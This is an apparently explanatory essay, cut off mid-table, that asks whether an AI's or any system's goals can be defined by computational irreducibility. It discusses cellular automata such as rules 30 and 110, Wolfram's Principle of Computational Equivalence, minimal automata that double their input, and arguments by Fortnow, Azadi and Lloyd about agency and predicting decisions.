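# Can purpose and goals be defined as computationally irreducible behaviour?

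## What are computational irreducibility and goal-directedness?

A falling stone, a storm and a chess program all follow rules, but people say only some of them have goals. Could the difference be how hard it is to work out what each will do, rather than any intention behind its behaviour?

Computational irreducibility gives that suggestion a technical form. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can learn its outcome much faster than by carrying out its steps. It is *computationally reducible* if someone can use a shortcut, such as a formula, to find the outcome without running every step. The fall of a stone from a tower is reducible because, ignoring air resistance, a simple formula gives the stone's height at any moment. Forecasters have no such formula for a storm, so they simulate the atmosphere step by step.

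*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's tendency towards some outcome explains its behaviour. People attribute it to a chess program when they say the program is trying to win. Philosophers and biologists have long argued over which systems have it. The definition of computational irreducibility doesn't mention beliefs, wishes or minds, so if goals could be defined in terms of it, counting computational steps would replace much of that argument.

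### Two small programs

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of irreducibility in the 1980s, largely from experiments with simple programs called cellular automata. A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells whose colours change in steps according to one fixed local rule. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) begins with a single line of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its left and right neighbours. Three adjacent cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading these eight next colours as the digits of a binary number.

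Under rule 254, a cell becomes black if it or either neighbour was black on the step before. Rule 30 takes slightly longer to state. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, the cell takes the previous colour of its left-hand neighbour; otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Here are the first steps of both from a single black cell, with 1 for black and a dot for white:

```
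step    rule 254     rule 30
 0      ....1....    ....1....
 1      ...111...    ...111...
 2      ..11111..    ..11..1..
 3      .1111111.    .11.1111.
 4      111111111    11..1...1
```

Rule 254 produces a solid block, which we can predict without running the rule. At step n the row holds exactly 2n + 1 black cells, so a cell at distance x from the centre is black if x is at most n and white otherwise. Applying the rule cell by cell up to step 1,000 takes about a million updates, while the formula gives the colour of any cell with one comparison.

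Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Regular stripes form along the left side of the pattern, but most of the rest looks disordered for as far as anyone has run it. The center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. It looks random enough that early versions of Wolfram's Mathematica software used the rule to generate random integers, according to the *Rule 30* entry in MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia.

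### A definition with a clock in it

Wolfram argues that most of the great successes of theoretical science were shortcuts for predicting what a system will do. For example, the formula for a planet's orbit gives its position a century from now without tracing the motion in between. A system is computationally irreducible when no such shortcut exists. In Wolfram's informal description, the only way to predict such a system is to go through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself does.

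The phrase "almost as many steps" needs a more precise definition, which Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye (2011) try to give in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They point out that for any single outcome, there is a fast program that just prints it. Irreducibility therefore has to concern an endless series of outcomes and one program that computes the nth outcome for every n. Their model of a computer is the Turing machine, a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. By a standard theorem, such a machine can be rebuilt to run faster by nearly any constant factor, so the definition has to depend on how the running time grows with n rather than on raw speed.

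By that measure they sort the 256 rules, each started from one black cell:

| Examples | Time to produce every row up to row n | Time to get row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 4, 12, 36 | grows like n | constant |
| Rules 2, 6, 16 | grows like n | grows like n |
| Rules 90, 158 | grows like n² | grows like n |
| Rules 30, 110 | grows like n² | unknown |

Rule 158, for example, has a shortcut that takes a moment to spot. Its even-numbered rows repeat the block 1110 and end with a 1, so one can write down row 1,000 without computing the rows before it.

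Zwirn and Delahaye wanted to capture the intuition that one has to follow roughly the same *path* as an irreducible system. Requiring only that no program gets row n in less time than the full simulation doesn't capture this, because a program could take a different path without being faster. For example, in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit of π without the earlier ones, but the effort still grows at least in proportion to n (Wolfram 2019, *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*). Requiring every program to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row and undo the alteration at the end.

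Their definition allows for programs that record the earlier rows in a different form. Let T(n) be the time the fastest full simulation takes to produce every row up to row n in order. Another program is an *approximation* of the simulation if, on its way to row n, it writes down a piece of data for each earlier row, in order, and one fixed helper program can turn each piece into the true row in negligible time. "Negligible" means that the ratio of the helper's time to T(n)/n, the simulation's average time per row, tends to zero as n grows. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes all its rows is an approximation of this kind.

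The speed limit then follows as a theorem. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton can be turned into a full simulation by running the helper each time the program writes down one of its pieces of data. The n extra conversions together take negligible time compared with T(n), so the original program can be faster than the fastest full simulation by at most a constant factor. The same definition works for any function from whole numbers to whole numbers, so it doesn't depend on cells and colours. The way the problem is represented may matter more, since *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) mentions earlier work in which irreducibility seemed to depend on it.

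### Undecidability, chaos, randomness and description length

People often confuse irreducibility with several related properties. A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. In the classic example, Alan Turing's halting problem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Irreducibility is a much weaker limitation. An algorithm can always compute row n of rule 30 in about n² cell updates, but there may be no faster way.

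Chaos makes prediction fail for want of information. In a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so a forecaster would have to measure the starting state with unlimited precision. Wolfram stresses that irreducibility bites even when the forecaster has all the information. Rule 30 begins from one black cell, which everybody knows exactly, and there is no rounding error anywhere. (A system can have both properties, and MathWorld does class rule 30 as chaotic.)

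Randomness, in the sense of a fair coin, is even further from computational irreducibility. Rule 30 gives the same column on every run. If the column passes a statistical test, that shows only that the test didn't detect a pattern, even though a one-line rule generated the column.

Description length is probably the easiest concept to confuse with irreducibility. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Row one million of rule 30 has about two million cells, but the rule, the single black starting cell and the number 1,000,000 describe it completely. The row is therefore extremely compressible but, as far as anyone knows, slow to compute. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but a program that contains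 the record can print it as fast as any program can print two million symbols.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by Kolmogorov complexity but dropped the idea because a growing solid block like rule 254's would have counted as irreducible. They also tried *logical depth*, Charles Bennett's term for roughly the time a string's shortest program takes to run. This is closer because it takes running time into account, but it applies to only one string at a time. If each outcome of a process is a single bit, every outcome is shallow, because one trivial program prints 0 and another prints 1. Finding out which bit comes at step n, for every n, could still be very slow.

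### What anyone has proved about rule 30

Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that specific examples, including rule 30, meet their definition. In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column. He asked whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to n. The first billion cells show no repetition and 500,025,038 of them are black, which suggests that the column never repeats and that the two colours occur equally often. But Wolfram cautions against relying on such evidence, citing a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random until about step 251 and then stays at one value for at least a million steps.

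All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the page of a small independent project on the problem. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells. No one has proved that any longer repeating pattern is impossible, including simple alternation.

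*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes some very fast shortcuts for computing the nth cell of the column. Such a shortcut would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, which reads the binary digits of n, lowest first, and returns the nth cell. It would need only about as many steps as n has digits. The paper uses the first 131,072 cells to prove that any such machine must have at least 8,191 states. The proof doesn't exclude larger machines or other kinds of shortcut.

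Even a full answer to Wolfram's third question might not settle the matter. A proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n steps would not rule out a shortcut that takes far fewer steps than the direct method's n² updates.

Looking complicated is poor evidence by itself that a function is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of likely irreducible functions includes the powers of 2 written in decimal, whose digits look messy. But Wolfram had described a shortcut nine years earlier, so this function is reducible. Repeated squaring skips most of the earlier powers and reaches the nth in about n(log n)³ operations, while the step-by-step method needs n². Wolfram suspects that systems that look complex but are reducible are very rare. He may be right, though failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists.

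### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common because of the *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. His main clue is universality. A universal system can carry out any computation if it is given a suitable starting state. Ordinary computers are universal, and so is rule 110, as Matthew Cook proved. In 2007 Alex Smith proved the same of a Turing machine with only two states and three symbols, and Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents the proof as new evidence for the Principle.

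Wolfram argues that irreducibility follows from the Principle. To predict a system in general, a predictor has to outrun it, which requires more sophisticated computations than the system performs. If the Principle is true, nothing can perform more sophisticated computations than a system whose behaviour is not obviously simple, so there is no general shortcut to predicting what such a system will do.

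The argument is weakest where it moves from sophistication to speed. Universality concerns what a system can compute, and two universal machines can take very different amounts of time to do the same computation. Zwirn and Delahaye derive a narrower result from a standard theorem, which is that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a modest factor, about (log n)², across all the programs it might run. Because this limit covers all those programs taken together, it leaves open whether one particular run, such as rule 30 from a single black cell, has a shortcut. Wolfram grants that proving a system universal does not show what it will do from a simple starting state, and the Principle is supposed to fill that gap.

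So the Principle is a thesis, not a theorem. Wolfram describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and he allows that observation could contradict it, the deduction behind it could be wrong, or the definition could prove useless. He also expects most statements that traditional mathematics can prove to be largely irrelevant to it, which makes it hard to challenge. Claims that a storm or a brain is computationally irreducible usually rest on this thesis and a long record of failed attempts to find a formula.

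### Goals, and some things that resemble them

People already conflate complicated behaviour with purpose in everyday speech. When they say that the weather has a mind of its own, Wolfram remarks, they attribute something like intelligence to the motion of a fluid. Whether they should depends on what they mean by "purpose", because the word has several senses and a system can have purpose in one sense but not in another.

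A *goal* here belongs to the system itself, and is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards, so that mentioning the outcome helps to explain the behaviour. For example, a cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird hops to the left.

The *purpose a designer gives* a thing belongs to the designer. A doorstop is for holding a door open, though it does nothing in particular to achieve this, and a stopped clock is still for telling the time. A *biological function* needs no designer. On a common account, it is the effect for which natural selection preserved a trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function, much as the stopped clock still has its purpose.

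An *optimiser* is a system that brings about outcomes ranking high on some measure, from many starting points. A strong chess program is an optimiser because it reaches won games from many different positions, though its makers' purpose may have been something else, such as selling phones. The definition depends only on what the system reliably does, not on whether it has a maker or a history of selection. Taken literally, it also includes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released, so calling something an optimiser does not establish that it has a goal.

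### Two claims to test

The proposal to define goals by irreducibility contains two separate claims, and the evidence for one may be no help to the other.

One claim is that irreducible behaviour is enough for a system to have a goal. If this is right, every system whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than by running it has a goal, including rule 30 if it is irreducible. A single irreducible system that plainly has no goal would refute the claim.

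The other claim is that a goal requires irreducible behaviour. A counterexample would be something that has a goal and is easy to predict. A thermostat that always brings a room back to 20 degrees is one candidate, if a thermostat has goals at all. A chess program is a less clear case, because its next move may be hard to predict even though its eventual win is easy to predict.

A definition needs both claims to hold. If only the second held, irreducibility would be necessary for having goals, but we would need another criterion to distinguish systems with goals from storms.

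## Does irreducible behaviour give a system a purpose?

The best argument that irreducible behaviour gives a system a purpose starts with the weather. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, an essay for the website Edge, Wolfram (2016) argues that the saying "The weather has a mind of its own" is less silly than it sounds. A brain takes in input, computes something and produces output, and a cloud that reacts to the temperatures around it does much the same. He once assumed that evolution had made the computations in brains far more sophisticated than those in clouds, but he gave up that assumption when he came to believe in the Principle of Computational Equivalence.

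The weather is probably irreducible too. Wolfram suspects that irreducibility is a larger obstacle to forecasting than chaos, which forecasters usually blame when their predictions fail. He suspects that over most of a weather map, small errors don't grow in the way chaos requires. In *A New Kind of Science*, he also uses irreducibility to explain why the human will appears free. Every component of a brain follows definite laws, but he suspects that no simpler law gives the brain's overall behaviour, so our decisions look free of law. He adds that a small cellular automaton can look free in the same way.

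If human goals come from the computations in human brains, and a storm's computations are just as sophisticated, then the storm might seem to have goals too.

The step also assumes that brains have goals *because* their computations are sophisticated, which looks wrong. The same laptop can run a chess program that plays to win or one that plays to lose. The laptop is equally powerful in both cases, but the programs' goals, if they have any, are opposite. So we can't tell which goal a system has, if any, from how sophisticated its computations can be.

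### Where Wolfram thinks goals come from

Wolfram doesn't take the step from irreducible behaviour to purpose either. In the Edge essay, he says that human goals come from the particulars of our biology, psychology and cultural history. A machine that thinks as well as a brain would have no such goals unless people gave it some: "An AI on its own does not have a goal." Purposes also change over time. He points out that someone from a thousand years ago would find it crazy to spend an hour walking on a treadmill.

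Wolfram's most useful example is a thought experiment that compares an ordinary rock with a box of electronics containing copies of a trillion human minds. Electrons do elaborate things in both. If the Principle of Computational Equivalence is right, the box's computations are no more sophisticated than the rock's. Wolfram instead distinguishes the two by their histories, because the activity in the box descends from human civilisation and the activity in the rock descends from geology. If irreducibility were enough for purpose, the rock would have purposes just as the trillion people do.

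History is a weak basis for a theory of goals, though. The rock has a history too, and it seems not to count only because it isn't ours. Wolfram (2018), in *Showing Off to the Universe*, says that we can't automate the choice of our own goals, "essentially by definition", which sounds more like a decision about what "goal" means than a discovery about machines. He is also less firm about the weather than the examples of the box and the rock suggest. We can say that the weather is trying to equalise temperatures between two places, but he thinks the question of whether it really is trying has no meaningful answer outside some larger human story.

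He does distinguish purpose from intelligence. In the Wolfram Institute's 2022 essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he calls the weather an "alien intelligence" based on its computations alone, but sees no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to those computations.

Wolfram thinks that living through history would be in some sense pointless if a shortcut could take us straight to the end. Irreducibility rules out such a shortcut, but it does so for the history of a rock too, so it doesn't help us tell which things have purposes.

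### Purpose as the simpler description

*A New Kind of Science* gives a more general account that begins with two ways of describing a system. A *description by mechanism* explains behaviour by the rules that produce it step by step, while a *description by purpose* explains it by the result it brings about or the constraint it satisfies. Wolfram holds that we can describe any system by mechanism, and that we often talk of purpose when doing so seems simpler.

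A ball rolling down a hill, an example from the Edge essay, can be described in terms of mechanism or purpose. Gravity changes the ball's motion a little at each moment, which is the mechanistic description, while the description by purpose is that the ball's whole path satisfies the principle of least action, a law of mechanics under which a quantity called the action is usually as small as possible. Both descriptions give the same path. Wolfram notes that people also talk of purpose when a physical system minimises its energy or when natural selection favours fitter animals, although neither involves what we would ordinarily call intelligence. Being able to describe something in terms of purpose is therefore not evidence of an intention.

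Wolfram points out that to say a system achieves a certain purpose is to summarise at least part of what it does. If the purpose is simple, then part of the behaviour has a simple summary, though the rest can be arbitrarily complex.

Rule 30 is hard to summarise in this way. Wolfram contrasts it with rule 110, whose behaviour has a local coherence that reminds him of machinery or of people going about some business. Rule 30 does a lot, but none of it seems coherent enough to achieve anything definite. Wolfram makes a similar point about the human will, which is that behaviour can be too random to seem willed, as well as too predictable to seem free. For example, we don't take continual random muscle twitches for deliberate acts, even when signals from the brain cause them. Both rules may well be irreducible, so irreducibility probably isn't what makes rule 110 look more purposeful.

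Wolfram says we can view rule 30 as achieving the purpose of performing a fairly sophisticated computation, which is useful because it generates sequences that look random. This is weak support for the view that irreducibility is enough for purpose, because every irreducible system would have the purpose of "performing a sophisticated computation". That purpose wouldn't distinguish rule 30 from a storm, and it explains nothing about how either behaves. Generating random-looking sequences is a more definite purpose, but it belongs to the people who put rule 30 into Mathematica, since the rule works the same way whether or not anybody has a use for it.

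### Signs that somebody made a thing for a purpose

Wolfram then asks a different question, whether somebody created a system with a given purpose in mind. If somebody did, the purpose would be the designer's, and the system might still have no goal of its own. Wolfram thinks we can often guess the answer but can never be sure just by looking at the system.

A simple, regular shape is a poor clue to whether something was made for a purpose. Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who saw a regular hexagon drawn in the sand could only imagine a rational cause for it. Wolfram replies that the wind makes hexagons in sand, and that a storm pattern around Saturn's north pole is also a hexagon. He also investigated a circle in New Zealand, 12 miles across and visible from space, with a cone volcano at its centre. The circle was visible because people had cut down the trees outside the border of a national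 park, not because of the volcano.

A better clue is how little a system does beyond what its supposed purpose requires. Suppose the purpose is to make a pattern that expands uniformly. Rules 254 and 30 do this at the same rate, but rule 254 does nothing else, while rule 30 also makes an intricate pattern between its edges that has no bearing on the expansion. Wolfram concludes that rule 254 is a much more plausible candidate for a system set up for this purpose. The disorder that counts against rule 30 is also what makes people suspect it is irreducible.

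Whether a feature is extraneous depends on the purpose being considered. The ornament on a fork doesn't help anyone eat, but, as Wolfram says, it may have another purpose, such as giving the diner a certain feeling about the fork.

### Automata that double their input

A stricter test is whether a system is the *minimal* one for the purpose, meaning that nothing simpler would do the job. Wolfram tries this out on cellular automata that double the width of the pattern they start from. Given a row of n coloured cells, the automaton has to end with 2n. Wolfram gives the details of three that succeed:

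| Rule | Colours | Steps for an input n cells wide | Steps when n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 6 | 2n² + n | 20,100 |
| (b) | 4 | 3n | 300 |
| (c) | 3 | 3n − 1 | 299 |

Rule (a) does one thing at a time, as a traditional engineer might. Rule (b) is faster because different parts of the row work in parallel. This is what rule (b) does to an input three cells wide. A dot stands for a blank cell, and the digits 1, 2 and 3 stand for the other colours. The last cell of the input has colour 2.

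```
step 0    112...
step 1    123...
step 2    2311..
step 3    3131..
step 4    1313..
step 5    11311.
step 6    11131.
step 7    11113.
step 8    111111
```

The 2 moves left through the input and leaves a 3 in each cell it has occupied. Each 3 then moves right until it reaches the end of the row, where it turns into a 1 and adds another 1 beside it. Three input cells produce three 3s, which add three cells. The nine rows, counting the input, match Wolfram's figure of 3n. This description by mechanism is much longer than the description by purpose, "It doubles its input."

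Rule (b) looks hard to improve on, but Wolfram searched for something simpler. With three colours there are 27 arrangements of three adjacent cells instead of eight, and therefore 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 possible rules. He found that 4,277 of them double their input, and of these rule (c) takes the fewest steps. He observes that the working rules often operate in ways that seem considerably more complex than most familiar artefacts, and that some look more like things that occur in nature. Someone who came across one of these rules would probably not guess from its appearance that it had a purpose. If they then learned that no simpler rule doubles its input, they would have some reason to suspect a designer.

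Minimality wouldn't be a strong reason to think a system has a purpose. Wolfram admits that existing technology nearly always fails this test. A computer's processor has a purpose, but nobody thinks it is the minimal device that could do its job, because engineers built it on decades of earlier designs. Wolfram also notes that the correct theory in fundamental physics is often the minimal one that fits basic observations, but unless something supernatural intervened, nobody created the laws of physics for a purpose. Even a search for a minimal rule proves little, since Wolfram says that one as straightforward as his own could happen in nature without any intelligence.

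The two clues can also conflict. Wolfram looked for the lowest-numbered rule whose centre column repeats a simple pattern of black cells at fixed distances. For a separation of 15, the rule he found produces 350 steps of complex behaviour away from the centre column before it settles down. The rule is minimal by one measure, but much of what it does is unnecessary for producing the pattern.

Irreducibility makes the test harder still because, as Wolfram points out, it can make minimal rules arbitrarily difficult to find. To show that a rule is minimal, one has to exclude every simpler rule, and if a simpler rule is irreducible, there may be no quicker way to learn what it does than to run it. Running it on a few inputs isn't enough. Wolfram reports a three-colour rule, number 1340716537107, that first fails to double its input at a width of 24.

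Wolfram could narrow his search of three-colour rules to 3²¹, or about ten billion. With four colours there are 4⁶⁴ rules, a number with 39 digits, so the same method quickly becomes hopeless. An observer who receives only a signal usually can't even start such a search because, he says, there is normally no way to tell which of the possible rules produced it.

### The digits of π

Whether it is simpler to describe a system by its purpose also depends on the concepts the observer already has. Someone who has learned geometry can say that a machine printing the digits of π is computing the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, which is a short description and a sensible goal. Someone without traditional mathematics would see digits in no apparent order, and Wolfram says that such a person would be unlikely to think that producing them could be a meaningful purpose. He thinks that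 producing the centre column of rule 30 could likewise look like a purpose to someone who works within the framework of his book, but to hardly anyone else.

Even doubling, which seems obvious to us, depends on having the idea of length. Wolfram compares it with nested patterns from the 1200s, which art historians reproduced for centuries without remarking on them, until fractals became popular and people had a way to talk about the patterns. He had similar trouble with a pattern from the 1300s. He wondered whether it was an early cellular automaton or something from number theory, but it was a list of 62 attributes of Allah in a square form of Arabic calligraphy.

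The case of π is a problem for deriving purpose from irreducibility. One observer sees a purpose in the machine and the other doesn't, but computing the digits takes the same number of steps in both cases, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. On Wolfram's account, purpose depends on whether the result has a short description. If a long, irreducible process produces something that can only be described as "whatever this process produces", nobody can state a purpose for it.

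Wolfram takes seriously the possibility that such a process has a purpose we can't recognise. He imagines aliens who can move stars around at will, and concludes that no arrangement of stars would prove that the aliens had a purpose, and that we can't rule out that the present arrangement represents one. But even an unrecognisable goal has to be one outcome rather than another, and the lack of a shortcut doesn't single out any outcome as the one a process tends towards.

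### Hard work as evidence

Wolfram comes closest to rejecting the claim when he considers what signal would prove that its sender had a purpose. One idea is to send the solution to a difficult mathematical problem, which would be easy to describe by the constraint it satisfies but hard to explain by a mechanism. Wolfram answers that a simple mechanism always exists in principle, because a machine can try every candidate until one satisfies the constraint. This search might take a lot of computation, but he says the amount of computation alone can't be the criterion, since many natural systems do more computation than the systems people typically set up for a purpose.

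Wolfram thinks that, by most measures, turbulence in the gas around a star would rather quickly do more computation than humans have done in their whole intellectual history. If the amount of computation were enough to give a system a purpose, there would be a stronger case for saying the gas has one than for saying we do.

In practice, complicated behaviour is, if anything, a sign that nobody designed a thing. Most natural objects look more intricate than most artefacts. Wolfram's explanation is that people usually need to foresee what the things they make will do, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether those things would serve their purpose. Natural processes presumably don't have this constraint. He expects the contrast to fade as technology advances, so it reflects how engineers work now more than what purpose is.

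### Complexity and desire

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow raised a related objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason about advanced AI as though it had preferences. Fortnow thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions and has no wants. He accepts that simple instructions can produce immense complexity, and he cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can tell for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. But he says we shouldn't take complexity, or our inability to understand an algorithm, as evidence of agency and desires.

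Rice's theorem is about undecidability, and Fortnow doesn't mention irreducibility, but his objection also applies to inferring desires from irreducibility. Somebody may later understand an algorithm that baffles us today, whereas an irreducible process has no shortcut for anyone, so a person who makes this inference isn't simply mistaking ignorance for evidence. Still, even if we could prove that no program computes rule 30's rows by a shortcut, we would be no closer to knowing whether rule 30 wants anything.

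Fortnow's other premise, that a machine has no wants because it only follows instructions, is weaker. A reader commenting under the post at Computational Complexity asks whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, then some things that compute do have desires, or at least appear to, and following instructions doesn't rule desires out. Fortnow's warning about complexity doesn't depend on this premise, so one can accept the warning and leave open whether machines could want things.

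### Why we might need to talk of purpose anyway

Another commenter at Computational Complexity suggests that if Rice's theorem makes it infeasible to predict a program from its physical workings, we may do better with the *intentional stance*. This is Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The same reply works for irreducibility, and it reveals an ambiguity in Wolfram's account. He says that we turn to purpose when this is simpler than describing the mechanism, but "simpler" could mean shorter to state or quicker to use. Irreducibility makes a mechanism slow to use without making it longer to state. An observer with limited time can't get far by following such a mechanism, so they have a good reason to use a description by purpose if there is one. In *What's Special about Life?*, Wolfram goes further and says that where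 there is irreducibility, we can't expect to find a simple narrative of a system's behaviour or any overall mechanism.

So irreducibility could explain why people find it so hard to avoid talking about purpose. Wolfram reports that Kant held a comparable view of nature in the 1790s. Kant thought we can't know whether natural things really have purposes, but we often have to think as if they did.

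Needing to describe a system as having goals doesn't mean that it has them, though. Someone on a beach with no forecast may find it useful to think that a storm wants to come ashore. Forecasters can instead simulate the air on a large computer and predict the weather several days ahead without mentioning what the storm wants. If a storm had goals only because we needed to speak of them, it would lose some of them whenever forecasters got a faster computer.

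The reply also assumes that a useful description by purpose is available, and irreducibility doesn't guarantee one. "The weather is trying to equalise temperatures" gives a rough idea of which way heat will flow, but not of whether it will rain on Tuesday. For most of rule 30's pattern, we don't have even a rough description like this. A description by purpose can help with prediction only if the behaviour has some regularity to summarise, and to that extent the behaviour is reducible. Wolfram believes that such "pockets" of reducibility inevitably exist within irreducible processes, and that a system has to use them to achieve any simple purpose.

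## Must a system with goals be unpredictable?

A system might need irreducible behaviour to have a goal, even if such behaviour isn't enough to give it one. This is somewhat intuitive, because it seems odd to say that a clockwork toy is trying to do something when we can predict everything it will do. We rarely find it odd to say this about a cat, whose behaviour we can't fully predict.

If goals *require* unpredictability, coins and storms can still be unpredictable without having goals. The LessWrong post *agent ontology a constraint based approach* goes too far by defining agency as an agent's tendency to surprise its environment. By that definition, a fair coin probably has more agency than a cat, because nobody can do better than guess how the coin will land.

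### From autonomy to undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove that autonomy implies unpredictability. Azadi defines genuine autonomy as a system's ability to regulate itself and pursue objectives. The minimal agent in the formal model has internal states and interacts with an environment, and its goal is a set of states. The argument has three steps:

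1. A system that is autonomous with arbitrary goals is Turing-complete, which is another word for universal.
2. Some questions about the future behaviour of a Turing-complete system are undecidable.
3. A system with undecidable questions about its behaviour is computationally irreducible.

The model takes goals as given, so even a perfect proof wouldn't define what a goal is. Any set of states can be a goal, including the states in which a particular rock lies at the foot of a hill. At best, the theorems could show that systems with goals are also unpredictable, which is all the converse claim requires.

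The first step is the hardest to accept. To prove it, Azadi maps the internal states of a universal machine onto states of the agent and uses the environment as the machine's tape. An agent that moved around, reading and changing its environment according to the right rules, would then carry out the machine's computation. But the definition of autonomy guarantees neither enough internal states nor an environment that works as a tape. Two states may be enough, since Alex Smith's universal machine has only two, as many as a thermostat. The tape is a bigger problem because it has to be endless and keep every mark until the agent returns to it.

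Any question about an agent's future behaviour is decidable if the agent and its environment have finite memory and follow fixed rules with no outside interference. If together they can store n bits, they have at most 2ⁿ possible configurations, so within 2ⁿ steps they must return to an earlier one, and from then on they repeat themselves. We can answer any question about what they will ever do by running them until this happens. With 10 bits, it takes at most 1,024 steps. With as many bits as a real animal and its surroundings would need, it would take impractically long, but the question would still be decidable.

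A system with goals can be predictable even when it has unlimited space. For example, a robot on an endless grid could go to any square we name by walking east or west and then north or south. It has infinitely many possible goals and reaches whichever one we give it, yet we can work out its whole route with simple arithmetic. If we send it to the square 300 east and 400 north, it will be 300 east and 200 north after 500 steps, and it will arrive after 700.

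Azadi could reply that "arbitrary goals" should include much stranger ones, such as standing on the square whose number is the output of some program. An agent that could pursue every goal like this would need to be able to run any program, so it would be Turing-complete. But the result would then follow from an extraordinary demand on what the agent can pursue. Cats can't pursue the output of an arbitrary program, yet we readily say they have goals because they pursue things like birds and warm places.

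### From undecidability to irreducibility

The second step is sound for a machine with unlimited memory. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a version for agents that interact with an environment. A simulator can run an agent and its environment together, step by step, so each agent corresponds to a computable function that takes a task and some random numbers and returns a record of what happened. Rice's theorem therefore limits what any algorithm can determine about the agents' behaviour, just as it does for programs.

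The theorem requires a class of agents as varied as the class of all programs. A class containing only thermostats also corresponds to computable functions, but we can easily determine how each one behaves. Even in the full class, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every agent. We can still predict some individual agents, such as one that stops immediately whatever happens.

The third step fails because a system can have undecidable questions about its distant future and still be easy to predict at any particular time. For example, a universal machine can be slowed down so that it waits 2ᵏ clock ticks after its kth useful step. The waiting doesn't affect whether the machine ever halts, so that question remains undecidable. But after a billion ticks the machine has taken only 29 useful steps. We can find its state by carrying out those steps and calculating how long it has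 waited, which is a large shortcut compared with simulating every tick.

Azadi's formula for irreducibility has a more basic problem. It uses a conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity, written K(output | input), in which the program is given the input. For a process that runs for t steps, the formula requires

K(output | input) ≥ t − c

where c is a constant. If one fixed program produces all the outputs, this can't hold for long, because the program itself is already a description of how to get from the input to the output. The complexity never exceeds the program's length plus another constant. For example, if the program is 1,000 bits long and the two constants add up to 100, the inequality fails for every run longer than 1,100 steps. If we also have to tell the program when to stop, this adds only about 20 bits for a run of a million steps.

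So no fixed program with unbounded running time satisfies the formula. This excludes Rule 30, every universal machine and every agent that follows a program. But more than 99.9 per cent of the possible records of t coin tosses satisfy the formula with c = 10, because there are fewer than 2ᵗ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than t − 10 bits. These results follow from wrongly using description length in place of running time.

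Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, which measures running time, could replace the formula. But someone would then have to prove that autonomous systems meet it, which nobody has done even for rule 30.

### Rule 110 again

Azadi also wants undecidability to provide a principled distinction between autonomous systems and others. But rule 110, a row of cells that change colour, which Azadi discusses in a corollary, is universal, so some questions about what it will eventually do are undecidable. No one has been able to name any objectives it has. Even if every autonomous system had undecidable behaviour, undecidability wouldn't be enough to identify the autonomous ones.

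The same difficulty arises when Azadi denies agency to AI systems. A program that can read and write an unlimited memory can be Turing-complete, whether or not we call it AI. If such a program lacks agency, the reason can't be that its behaviour is decidable.

If agents can run any program and have unlimited memory, no single method can answer every question about what all of them will eventually do. This limit applies to them because they are universal machines, and it doesn't imply that an agent must be universal to have a goal.

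### Can you predict your own decision?

The physicist Seth Lloyd starts from the familiar experience of not knowing what we will decide until we have decided. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), he defines a *decider* as anything that takes in inputs, processes them and makes a decision. He models deciders as computers that answer yes or no, and argues that even deterministic ones can't in general predict their own decisions.

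Lloyd gets a first version of this result from the halting problem. No general method can predict, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision, let alone which one. He recognises that this matters little in practice, because real deciders have limited time. A dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives every decider a time limit T, which depends on the lengths of its description and of the question, and counts a failure to answer by then as "no".

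We can now always learn the answer by waiting for the deadline. Lloyd's second result is that no general method of prediction can always beat it. To see why, number the deciders and the questions, and write the answers in a table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A small corner of such a table might look like this:

```
              question
              0   1   2   3
decider 0     1   0   0   1
decider 1     0   0   1   1
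decider 2     1   1   1   0
decider 3     0   1   0   0

decider g     0   1   0   1
```

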